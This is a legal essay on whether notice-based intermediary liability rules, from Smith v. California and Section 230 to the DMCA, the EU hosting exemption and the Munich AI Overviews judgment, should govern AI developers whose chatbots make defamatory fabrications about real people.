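# Does knowledge-based intermediary liability make sense for AI model developers?

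## How hosts came to be liable only for what they know

Under knowledge-based liability, a company that stores or passes on other people's content is liable for unlawful material only if it knew of the material and did not act. Some version of this rule governs websites in much of the world, and legislatures and courts worked out most of its details before chatbots were in wide use. It is an open question whether the rule makes sense for companies whose models generate the content themselves.

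Suppose someone posts on an online forum that a doctor named Marsh lost her license for selling prescriptions, and this is false. The forum is a host, meaning a service that stores content its users supply. The user who wrote the sentence is the obvious person to sue, and the company running the forum probably didn't know the sentence existed until Marsh complained. Now suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marsh and gets the same sentence. This user only asked a question. The chatbot has a model developer, the company that trained the generative model, and a deployer, the company that offers it to the public in a product, though often one firm is both. As with the forum, nobody at either company wrote the sentence or had seen it, but in this case no outsider wrote it either.

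Lawyers took about forty years to work out when a forum is liable for what its users post. The reasons they gave along the way matter more here than the answer they reached.

### Publishers, distributors and a Los Angeles bookshop

Defamation law has long divided the businesses that spread a libel into publishers and distributors. Publishers, such as newspapers, choose and edit what they print, and the law holds them responsible for a libelous letter to the editor much as if they had written it. Distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, pass on finished work in bulk and are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that a particular item was defamatory.

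The constitutional reason for holding distributors to a lighter standard comes from *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, and the California courts read it as requiring no proof that the bookseller knew what was in the book. They sentenced one shop's proprietor to jail, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Brennan wrote that "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden": a bookseller who could be jailed for any book on his shelves would stock only those he had inspected, and because nobody can inspect very many, lawful books would disappear along with the obscene ones.

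The prosecution compared the ordinance to food law, under which a distributor is liable for impure food even if he was careful. Brennan wrote that a state may make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but that the freedoms of speech and of the press prevent it from doing the same to booksellers. The prosecution also warned that booksellers would lie about what they knew. Brennan replied that courts routinely infer states of mind from circumstances and don't need an eyewitness who saw the bookseller reading the book.

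The Court struck down a criminal law that had no mental element, so *Smith* rules out only strict criminal liability for booksellers. The Court expressly left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further, and it did not decide what mental state short of actual knowledge would be enough. Justice Black agreed with the result but thought even this protection was weak, because a legislature could bring back the same censorship by adding a few words about knowledge to the old law.

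Online services faced the bookseller's problem on a larger scale. CompuServe, an early subscription service, carried Rumorville, a newsletter from an outside firm, and a would-be competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the federal court for the Southern District of New York ruled for CompuServe without a trial. In a passage that the Digital Media Law Project quotes, the court found that CompuServe had "no more editorial control over such a publication than does a public library", and that examining every publication for libel was no more feasible for CompuServe than for any other distributor.

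Four years later, a New York trial judge reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An unknown user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused a Long Island securities firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service and, according to the opinion excerpted in Issues in Internet Law, had expressly likened itself to a newspaper. Internet Library lists the practices that influenced the judge, including content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines. These practices fell far short of reviewing every post, but the judge still treated Prodigy as a publisher. *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that he distinguished Prodigy from services that work like a library because Prodigy exercised editorial power over the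 material it offered.

Together, the two rulings gave services a perverse incentive not to moderate, because a service that removed some of the worst posts became liable for all the ones it missed, while one that reviewed nothing kept the distributor's protection.

### Section 230 and the rejection of notice

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main provision bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." Another clause protects providers who remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. The conference report on the bill listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

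An "information content provider" is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The immunity therefore covers a forum for its users' posts but not for posts its own staff write. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's information is now in dispute.

Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, and Kenneth Zeran based his lawsuit against America Online (AOL) on that omission. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted notices on AOL advertising T-shirts that joked about the attack and listing Zeran's phone number for orders. He received many abusive calls, including death threats. AOL took down the first notice after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that once AOL knew about the notices, it should be liable as a distributor, as a bookshop would be.

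The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It reasoned that a distributor who is liable after notice is still liable for publishing, so distributor liability is one variety of what Congress had excluded. The court also objected to the incentives that a notice rule would create. A service would have to look into each complaint and decide quickly whether the statement is defamatory. Because only keeping it risks liability, the service will remove it, and anyone who dislikes a post can get rid of it by complaining. The court added that a service that monitored its own boards would gain knowledge that could make it liable. Notice liability would therefore bring back the penalty on moderation that Congress had just abolished.

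American hosts are therefore not liable for defamatory posts by their users, even when they know the posts are defamatory. A forum can believe Marsh's complaint, leave the post up and owe her nothing. But Section 230 does not cover intellectual property law, for which Congress chose a different rule.

### Notice and takedown in copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 created several safe harbors, which exempt companies from liability as long as they meet stated conditions. Section 512(c), the safe harbor for hosts, covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". The Eleventh Circuit described its conditions in *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2026). A host must adopt and carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, promptly remove infringing material once it learns of it, whether from a notice or on its own, and not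 profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. To have such control, a host must exert "substantial influence" over what its users do or induce them to infringe; the power to delete material, which every host has, is not enough.

A service usually learns of infringement through a notice from the copyright owner. The owner identifies the work and the infringing material, and gives enough information for the service to find the material. The notice also includes a signature, contact details and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The service must then remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously", which Congress did not define.

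The service then tells the user who posted the material that it has been removed. The user may send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. A service that follows this procedure owes no damages to the copyright owner for having stored the material or to the user for having taken it down.

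A service can also lose the safe harbor without receiving any notice, so courts had to decide what "knowledge" means. The Second Circuit gave the standard answer in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). Actual knowledge is awareness that a particular item infringes. Red-flag knowledge is awareness of facts that would make a particular item's infringement obvious to a reasonable person. General knowledge that infringement is happening somewhere on the site satisfies neither test. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of its streams contained copyrighted material, but the court held that this was not enough by itself to remove YouTube's protection. It reasoned that a service can meet its duty to take down infringing material promptly only if it "knows with particularity which items to remove", a phrase the Eleventh Circuit quotes. The Second Circuit nonetheless sent the case back to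 the trial court because some internal emails suggested that YouTube's staff had known about particular clips.

Companies might respond by taking care not to find out. Many courts treat such willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, as a form of knowledge. *Viacom* allowed the doctrine to be used under the DMCA, again only for specific items. Under section 512(m), a service keeps the safe harbor even if it never monitors its site or looks for infringement, so declining to search is not willful blindness. A service could be willfully blind, however, if it refuses to open a link that it strongly suspects leads to a pirated film.

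Athos Overseas, which owns the copyright in many classic Mexican and Latin American films, argued that notice of one infringing clip on YouTube should count as knowledge of others. YouTube had offered it Content ID, a system that rights holders can use to find and block matching videos. Athos declined because it thought the user agreement "monopolistic and abusive", and paid a law firm to find and report clips one at a time. YouTube removed every clip reported. YouTube also computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each video that users upload. Athos reasoned that once it had reported one infringing clip, YouTube could use the hash to find the others.

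The court found that the record did not support this. YouTube did not run its matching tools across the whole site on its own initiative; rights holders had to supply material and decide what to do with the results. More importantly, a match does not establish infringement, because the clip may be fair use, or the uploader may hold a license or own the film. Someone has to make a legal judgment about each possible infringement the tools list, and section 512(m) excuses a service from that investigation. Athos's many notices also did not give YouTube red-flag knowledge of videos that none of them had named. The judges ruled only on the record before them and declined to say how section 512(c) would apply to a service with different technology.

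*Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, disputes the demand for specificity. It argues that red-flag knowledge may be general, since the red-flag clause refers to "infringing activity" where the actual-knowledge clause refers to "the material". On that reading, a chief executive who showed awareness of a news article calling her site a den of infringement might have given a jury enough to find red-flag knowledge. The Eleventh Circuit did not have to decide the question but doubted this reading, at least for a site that hosts videos. If general awareness triggered the duty to remove, the host would have to scour its site and still could not tell whether it had removed enough. That argument is good as long as a company can do nothing about infringement except remove items.

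### The European hosting exemption

The European Union made knowledge the general test for hosts' liability for all kinds of unlawful content. Under Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host was not liable for information it stored at a user's request if it had no actual knowledge of anything illegal, or if it removed the material expeditiously once it knew. Claimants seeking damages could rely on less than actual knowledge, namely the host's awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) stress in *When Hosting Becomes Doing* that the article only protected hosts from liability and did not create it. A host that lost this protection was liable only if some other national or EU law made it so.

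Article 15 added that member states could not impose a general duty to monitor. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has defended this ban partly on grounds of privacy and partly out of a concern similar to Brennan's, that a filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2019). However, the CJEU's 2019 ruling in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* allows a national court to make a host search for content that an order has identified, provided that automated tools can find it and the host need not assess it independently (García Vidal, 2026, *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*). Because a judge has already done the legal assessment, an order about one item in Europe can also cover its copies, whereas a private notice to YouTube in Florida could not.

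The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, kept this scheme and added to it. Article 6 repeats the hosting exemption and Article 8 the ban on general monitoring. Under Article 7, which is new, a provider does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily checks for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. This is how Europe addresses the Prodigy problem. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices electronically. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact electronic location, normally identifies the sender and includes a statement of good faith. Such a notice creates actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Marsh's notice would probably qualify if she attached an official record showing that she still holds her license, but a bare denial might not be enough.

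But the exemption has always covered only hosts whose role is neutral. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the CJEU held that an operator that optimizes the presentation of sellers' offers or promotes them loses the exemption for those offers, because this "active role" gives it knowledge of them or control over them. This exception seemed to apply only to unusual cases until three rulings between December 2025 and July 2026 made it much broader.

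In *Russmedia*, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace stating that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025) reports that the company removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. Under the knowledge rule alone she would have lost, as she did in a Romanian appeal court. The CJEU held that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse to publish. The marketplace could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

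The exemption still applies to claims outside data protection, but how much protection that leaves is uncertain, because a false statement about a named person is very often personal data. One critic on Verfassungsblog (2025) accused the Court of demanding a comprehensive monitoring system for public communication online. *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), on the same blog, observed that the judgment can be read broadly or narrowly, and that interested parties were already choosing between the two readings.

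*Coyote System*, decided on June 16, 2026, concerned which services qualify for the exemption at all. Coyote runs a driving-assistance service that relays its users' alerts about roadside police checks. The CJEU explained in *Information society services* (2026) that a host must have neither knowledge of the information nor control over it, and that a provider exercises control if it uses an algorithm to determine "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information goes out. García Vidal concludes that knowledge and control are now separate grounds for losing the exemption. A company that controls its users' information in this way loses the exemption even if the process is automated and the company doesn't know what the information is. Only categorizing and indexing information to make it easier to find remain clearly safe.

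A month later the Court applied the knowledge ground to Google. Italy's communications regulator had fined the company €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling, and had ordered it to remove 630 of them. Google shared advertising revenue with the videos' creator. Before agreeing to this, it had examined his channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. In the judgment, reproduced by kanzlei.biz in *EuGH* (2026), the Court treated this examination as giving Google specific knowledge of the channel's essential content, even if software carried it out. The Court still lets a host that comes across an illegal item, or hears of one from a complainant, keep the exemption if it then acts, since otherwise the article would be pointless. It also does not consider a host active just because the host runs detection software.

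The EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks *Coyote System* is a mistake. It argues that every host has some control over its users' content, and that hardly any social network would be protected if arranging posts were enough to lose the exemption. It also points out that the CJEU assumed in its 2021 *YouTube and Cyando* ruling that a platform which ranks and recommends videos could qualify, and that the DSA's drafters rejected proposals to strip the exemption from platforms that organize or promote content. These are strong arguments about what the legislature intended, but weaker ones about what the law now is. Under the DSA's preamble, recommending content does not give a platform specific knowledge of it, but *Coyote System* is about control, and the Court has said that a host with control can lose protection even without knowledge. The EFF may do better to distinguish the case on its facts.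 Coyote merged its users' reports into what the Court's Advocate General called a new "information layer". If that feature determined the outcome, the case is less of a threat to social networks than it first appears, but a greater one to companies whose software composes new text out of other people's.

### Four assumptions

The American and European rules differ in scope and detail, but both make sense only under certain assumptions about the content and the company that carries it.

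One is that someone else wrote the content. The DMCA protects storage at a user's direction, and the European exemption covers information that a user provided. This matters partly because blame belongs first to the speaker, and partly because a counter-notice needs an author who knows where the material came from and cares enough to defend it. The author may be hard to find, as in *Zeran* and *Russmedia*, but there is one. The chatbot's sentence about Marsh has no such author, unless it is the user whose question prompted it.

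The rule also assumes that the host cannot check everything. Brennan's argument rested entirely on this assumption, and CompuServe's rested mostly on it. But the assumption depends on how much work checking takes, and courts revise it when checking is easy. In trademark law, the Second Circuit refused to hold eBay liable on general knowledge that some of its 100 million listings were for counterfeits. The Eleventh Circuit did hold the owners of a discount mall liable after a sunglasses maker warned them about counterfeits without naming the tenants selling them, because walking past 130 booths to look for fakes would have taken little effort. Both courts framed the issue as knowledge, but the outcomes differed because checking would have been much harder for eBay than for the mall's owners.

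The rule also assumes that the item is fixed and can be located. A DMCA notice must enable the service to find the material, an Article 16 notice gives its exact address, and the specific knowledge required under *Viacom* is possible only if there are specific items to know about. The forum post about Marsh sits at one address and reads the same to everyone who visits, but the chatbot's sentence appeared in one person's conversation, and the next person to ask may get a different answer.

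Finally, the rule assumes that removal ends the harm, or enough of it for the law to release the host from liability. This was doubtful for hosts well before generative models. Russmedia took its advertisement down within the hour, but the copies stayed up. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes a case that the Frankfurt Regional Court decided against Meta in September 2026. Swindlers had used the name of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder to sell fraudulent investments on Facebook and Instagram. The company reported more than 250 fake profiles and advertisements in a single month. Meta eventually took down those the company reported, but new ones appeared almost daily, and Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to finding and reporting them.

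## The case for holding developers liable after notice

Even if the chatbot's sentence about Marsh has no outside author, one can argue that its developer should be liable for it only after she complains. No employee chose the sentence. The people who trained the model knew that it would sometimes invent facts about real people, but they could not have predicted which ones, because that depends on what users ask and how the model happens to answer. The company learns from Marsh's complaint which claim is false, whom it concerns and how to check it, and can then take specific action. On this view, the law makes liability depend on knowledge because nobody can fix an error they can't identify, and that reason applies no matter who or what composed the words.

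In one respect, a notice rule may suit chatbots better than forums. In *Zeran*, the Fourth Circuit feared that hosts would delete any post that drew a complaint, at the expense of its author, who was often the only person able to defend it. When a chatbot stops repeating a claim about Marsh's license, no author loses a post. But if the claim was true, readers lose accurate information and nobody will file a counter-notice for them, so the company still has to judge complaints with some care.

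### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, made the American version of this argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A chatbot had given him an account of the federal prosecution of a real man, whom he calls R.R. The chatbot had made up both the prosecution and the quotations it attributed to real publications.

Volokh thinks the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as fully as a newspaper's articles, so he applies newspaper libel rules to AI companies. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official can win only by proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases extended this requirement to public figures. A model has no mind, so Volokh looks for actual malice at the company, whose staff almost certainly know nothing about R.R. when they design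 the product.

R.R. then writes to the company, pointing out that a news database contains none of the quotations and that no record of a prosecution exists. Someone at the company now knows that its program is producing a particular falsehood. Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that if the company does not act fairly promptly and the falsehood keeps appearing, the company is publishing it knowingly or at least recklessly. Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a man sued a newspaper for libel. He had made tapes available to the newspaper that supported his side of the story, but nobody on the staff had listened to them. The Supreme Court held that such purposeful avoidance of the truth can amount to actual malice. An AI company will receive many more denials than a reporter does, but Volokh doesn't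 think the volume excuses it from reading them.

Volokh expects the company to add an output filter, not retrain its model. The filter would compare each answer with a table of assertions known to be false, and each valid complaint would add an entry. Volokh concedes that it would miss some paraphrases and block some innocent sentences, but he would require only reasonable steps. He worries little about users who deliberately trick the filter, since few people will bother and those who do will probably distrust what they get. A company that considers even this impossible would have to prove it. Volokh doubts that a firm whose model does well on the bar exam would be unable to check an answer for one man's name beside an embezzlement conviction. That comparison is more rhetorical than technical, because a model's exam performance doesn't show how well the company can control its output.

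Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate when its model accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the person accused says the source is wrong. His clear cases for liability are fabrications that a clerk could check in a few minutes.

Blocking the claim protects the company only from liability for *knowing* defamation. Private figures can often win by proving negligence, at least if they can show actual harm. Volokh treats these negligence suits separately, by analogy to defective products. A plaintiff would identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have built in. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives several examples, none of which depends on a complaint. The software could stop using quotation marks if its quotations are usually wrong, or recheck any answer that accuses someone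 of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for more detail about a professor it had linked to plagiarism allegations, it withdrew the allegations, which suggests that an automatic recheck might have caught the error.

Volokh's notice rule is therefore a minimum. He argues that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, which must act once someone tells them a book is libelous. He also sees good reasons to go further, because AI companies make the software that produces the falsehoods. Marsh, who is probably a private figure, could use the notice rule but would not be limited to it.

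Volokh has since kept this position but proposed a cruder filter. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Volokh (2025) discussed Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert who sued Microsoft. Microsoft's software had described his career correctly but then attributed to him the felony conviction and eighteen-year sentence of another man with the same name. Two Wikipedia entries exposed the mistake, so Volokh thought Microsoft would know of it once Battle had pointed them out. His proposed filter would check the names in each answer against a list of reported falsehoods, and withhold the answer if a listed name appeared in the same sentence or paragraph as a word such as "felony". It would also block some true statements. Volokh accepted this as a consequence of releasing software that can do such damage, and noted that some chatbots already refuse to discuss certain names. In The Volokh Conspiracy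 (2025), he applied the same reasoning to *Starbuck v. Google*, writing that if the output continued after Google's lawyers knew it was false, this might show actual malice.

An older article by Volokh shows that the case for liability after notice doesn't require treating the developer as an intermediary. *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (Volokh, 2021) considered a writer who innocently posts a falsehood online and later learns of the mistake. Courts had not settled whether the writer must then correct it. Volokh tentatively argued for liability, by analogy to an old rule that makes landowners liable for defamatory material on their property once they know it is there. If he is right, a developer could have a duty that begins with notice even if its model's output is treated as its own speech.

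### The autocomplete ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), had already combined the two ideas in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The plaintiffs were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and its founder, R.S. In May 2010, R.S. found that when he typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with either, and that no search result suggested one. Google's program had derived the suggestions partly from how often other users had typed the same combinations.

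The lower courts dismissed the claim. The appeal court in Cologne thought a sensible user would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for those words or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that Google designs the suggestions to be useful and that users expect them to relate to the name they are typing. It held that the suggestions therefore conveyed a factual link between R.S. and fraud, which it had to assume was false at that stage of the case.

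The BGH also refused to treat Google as a host. Google's own software, not a third party, had joined the name to the accusation, so the suggestions were Google's "own" content and fell outside the German version of the hosting exemption. *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, therefore classes Google in this case as a creator of content.

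The court did not hold Google fully responsible. Developing and running the software was a lawful business that the German constitution protects. The software was not designed to defame anyone, and damaging combinations arose only when users searched in certain ways. The court concluded that it could fault Google only for failing to take adequate precautions. German law treats such a failure as an omission, for which a party is liable only if it could have acted and could reasonably have been expected to. Matzneller (2013) explains in *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google "Autocomplete" Suggestions* that Google did not have to check suggestions in advance and was in principle liable only once it knew of a violation, but had to prevent further violations after a victim complained. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne.

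The ruling is the closest precedent for a knowledge rule on machine-made text, because it treats whose content it is and when the company must act as separate questions, while the hosting exemption combines them. But Google had a stronger case on the facts than a chatbot developer would. The court could trace the offending words to what people had typed, whereas a model may invent an accusation that no one has made. A suggestion is also a short, fixed string. Google's stopped appearing after a court served it with an interim injunction, but a chatbot can phrase the same accusation in countless ways. The BGH weighed R.S.'s reputation against Google's freedom to do business and the usefulness of the feature, so a court could use the same method and still rule against a developer whose product states outright that a named doctor sold prescriptions.

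### Who may complain, and to whom

In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Chuqi Feng, a doctoral candidate in Munich, builds a general framework on the autocomplete ruling. Feng finds no ready-made rule in EU law. The DSA's exemption doesn't directly apply, because a model's answer is not information that a user supplied for storage, and the EU's product liability rules don't cover harm to reputation or copyright infringement. Feng therefore turns to German tort law and would hold providers liable for negligently omitting to prevent unlawful output, partly on the ground that the AI system, not its provider, generates the content. That claim is hard to reconcile with the BGH's finding that the suggestions came directly from Google. The framework doesn't need the claim, because the BGH still found an omission in that case.

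Feng argues that a provider has knowledge only when a person knows of a specific unlawful output. Information inside the model doesn't count, because deciding that a statement is unlawful takes human judgment. A provider may also be liable for what it should have noticed, but only where the illegality is plain from the circumstances. Voluntary checks should not by themselves create a presumption of knowledge. Feng therefore criticizes a judgment of the Kiel regional court, then under appeal, about a portal that published errors in business information it had compiled automatically. The court held the portal's operator directly responsible without asking whether the operator knew of the errors. Feng thinks this approach would force providers to monitor every output.

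Under the framework, a deployer that offers a chatbot to the public must act on notices, and so must a developer that runs its own public service. Less expectedly, a developer that only supplies other businesses, or releases an open-weight model, would in principle owe nothing even if Marsh sent it proof. Feng reasons that business customers choose how to use the model and can better foresee what will go wrong, and that contracts can shift some of the cost back to the developer. This reasoning is persuasive for a hospital that licenses a chatbot and can filter its answers. The exemption is harder on Marsh when thousands of people run their own copies of an open-weight model, though a duty to block would achieve little there because the developer can't reach those copies.

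Feng would allow liability without notice for unusually risky services. A court in Hangzhou considered a platform where users trained and shared add-on models that reliably drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The platform's base model could not produce a particular image of him from his name alone. The court held that offering the training service justified a stricter duty of care, so the platform could be liable without any notice from the copyright owner.

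Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, also divide responsibility by role, but they address copyright and rely on immunity. They would update the DMCA's safe harbor by giving data suppliers, model developers and deployers graduated protection in return for duties suited to each role. Their "AI harbour" could cover a developer that offers no public service of its own, which Feng's notice duty would not. A company that breaks Feng's rule commits a tort, while one that fails to meet a safe harbor's conditions loses a defense, and the claimant must still prove infringement.

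The narrowest proposal is in *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), which Spence Purnell wrote for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Purnell takes Section 230 to cover chatbots normally, and would lift its protection only if five conditions hold. The model must have fabricated a factual claim that nobody can trace to an existing source, and the user must not have asked for it or planted it. The company must have received a detailed notice, the claimant must show concrete harm, and the company must then have failed to act within a reasonable time. Purnell credits much of this to Volokh, but he treats Volokh's minimum level of liability as the maximum. Volokh thinks Section 230 may protect a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data, but not one that makes up a falsehood itself. Under his scheme, a private figure also may not need to have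 given notice.

| | Who may complain | What the complaint must show | What the company must then do | Liability without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volokh | The person defamed, in his examples | That a claim is false, with evidence the company can check | Take reasonable steps, fairly promptly, to block the claim | Yes, for negligence toward private figures |
| BGH | The person affected | An unlawful violation of personality rights | Prevent such violations in future | Only if the company learns of the violation in another way |
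| Feng | Injured parties and, for public services, trusted flaggers | A specific output that is clearly unlawful | Filter out that output and close variants, with human review where necessary | Where illegality is obvious or the service is unusually risky |
| James Madison Institute | The person harmed | The exact prompt and output, and why the claim is false and defamatory | Remove, correct or otherwise mitigate within a reasonable time | None |

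Two recent lawsuits show why it matters what a complaint must establish. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Sergii Grybniak of selling crypto tokens in an unregistered and fraudulent offering. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he settled without admitting them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Grybniak alleges that Google's and X's systems told users that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception, and continued to do so after he pointed out the error. Volokh could find no ruling to that effect. He counts these as the eighth and ninth such suits in U.S. courts.

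Checking R.R.'s complaint takes one database search, but checking Grybniak's requires reading a summary judgment ruling and a settlement, and knowing which securities provisions require an intent to deceive. Volokh's rule can probably cover Grybniak's complaint, since public documents are enough to check it and nobody has to decide whether the SEC was right. Purnell's rule might not, because he would generally send someone who complains about a summary of an existing claim to the claim's original author, and the SEC never wrote that a court had found fraud. If a court treated the model's output as a bad summary instead of a fabrication, Grybniak would have nobody to sue for the part that the model added.

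### Answers that nobody else sees

In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Jiawei Zhang (2024) predicts a "transplant rejection" if notice rules are extended from copyright to chatbots. He argues that takedown works for copyright because infringement happens in public, the evidence is fairly concrete and removal takes little effort. A chatbot, by contrast, answers one person in private. Zhang adds that a critical user may not believe a false answer, and that society suffers no substantial harm unless the user spreads it.

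This argument is weak for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* explains that a statement is published once it reaches one person other than its subject, and that the law has long applied to private letters and comments on former employees. If the only reader is the clinic that was about to hire Marsh, she loses the job even if no one else sees the answer. Zhang's point fits misinformation in general, where the main harm is to public understanding.

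Private answers cause a different problem, which Lin and Guan raise about copyright. The output goes straight to the user, so the person it injures has trouble detecting it. Marsh can't report a sentence she has never seen, and the clinic has no reason to show it to her. She can question the chatbot about herself, as R.S. did with Google's search box, but an innocuous answer doesn't show what the clinic read earlier. Purnell's requirement that a notice identify the exact prompt and output makes reporting even harder. Feng's trusted flaggers might help, but only if they knew which names to check.

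A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, expects a victim to struggle to prove causation and damages if she hears from a friend that a certain query produces a falsehood about her but can't find out who else has seen it. She could still send a notice and get the falsehood blocked. Volokh notes that companies may have logs of who asked what, which could also help her prove damages if a court ordered a company to search them. The people most likely to discover a falsehood in time are those who check their own names often, and they are probably public figures more often than doctors like Marsh.

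Zhang's other two doubts are about clarity and cost. He expects a flood of vague, subjective complaints, each pushing companies to clean up their data and retrain their models. That would be a serious burden if the rule covered all "problematic" output. If it covered only false statements of fact about named people, and required complainants to provide evidence, a company could reject most complaints quickly. It could also use Volokh's filter instead of retraining its models, if the filter works. Zhang accepts the voluntary complaint systems that chatbot companies already run, but objects to making such systems compulsory.

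### The first victim

Suppose that in March the clinic asks the model about Marsh and turns her down. In June a friend shows her the model's answer, she complains, and the company blocks the claim within a day. If the company can be liable only for what happens after notice, it owes her nothing for the lost job.

Hosting law also exempts hosts from liability for harm they didn't know about, but Marsh could still sue the person who wrote the post, and there is no such person when a chatbot writes the statement. Volokh made a similar point against proposals for a new Section 230 to cover AI, which he said would leave nobody responsible for a ruined reputation. He expected legislators to insist on some form of compensation, and he compared AI companies to makers of self-driving cars, whom nobody proposes to exempt from all accident liability to encourage the technology. He was objecting to complete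 immunity, but a rule that imposes liability only after notice has the same effect for harm that occurs before the complaint.

Defenders of such a rule can answer that fault-based law often leaves injured people to bear their own losses. Feng argues that people could hardly act if they were liable for every remote danger, and that a provider that took proper precautions should not be liable merely because an output turned out to be unlawful. *Sullivan* likewise denies damages to an official defamed by a newspaper's honest mistake. But American law accepted that result to protect debate about public officials, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Supreme Court let private people recover for negligence. Feng's argument also gives no reason to excuse a provider that took no precautions until somebody complained.

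The case for holding developers liable after notice is therefore much stronger than the case for holding them liable only after notice. A company that has proof of a particular falsehood and keeps producing it has little excuse, whatever the law calls its role. It doesn't follow that the company was blameless before it had proof. Microsoft learned from Battle's complaint that its software had confused him with a criminal, and also that the software could merge two people who share a name. A duty that covers only the reported claim would protect Battle from a repetition but leave the next person confused with a namesake to discover the error himself.

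## The case for treating model output as the developer's own speech

A hosting exemption covers only information that someone else supplied. On the simplest reading, it therefore never applies when a chatbot makes up a claim about Marsh, regardless of what the company knew. The company then faces liability for its own act (direct liability), as a newspaper does for its articles.

The absence of an outside author doesn't quite prove that the company is the author, since no employee chose or believed the words. The argument therefore also relies on the company having built the system, chosen to offer its answers to the public, and presented them as answers rather than as a list of what other people had written. In May 2026, a German court accepted both parts of this argument in a case against Google.

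### The Munich AI Overviews judgment

In January 2026, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when people typed in the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's generative AI writes and places above the ordinary search results. The January 20 overview began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. A second version, on January 26, also claimed that the publisher billed people based on phone calls that had never happened.

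Both versions tied the publisher to other firms with a reputation for subscription traps, and the first also named the publisher's subsidiary. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that none of the pages Google had linked made this connection. The first source Google listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention either publisher.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On February 10, a search still produced a text similar in its main points. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but the publishers had already gone to court. On May 28, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims,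 with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes an infringement, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018 the BGH classed search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation. Google claimed the same treatment for its overviews, which it described as another way of displaying what third parties had published.

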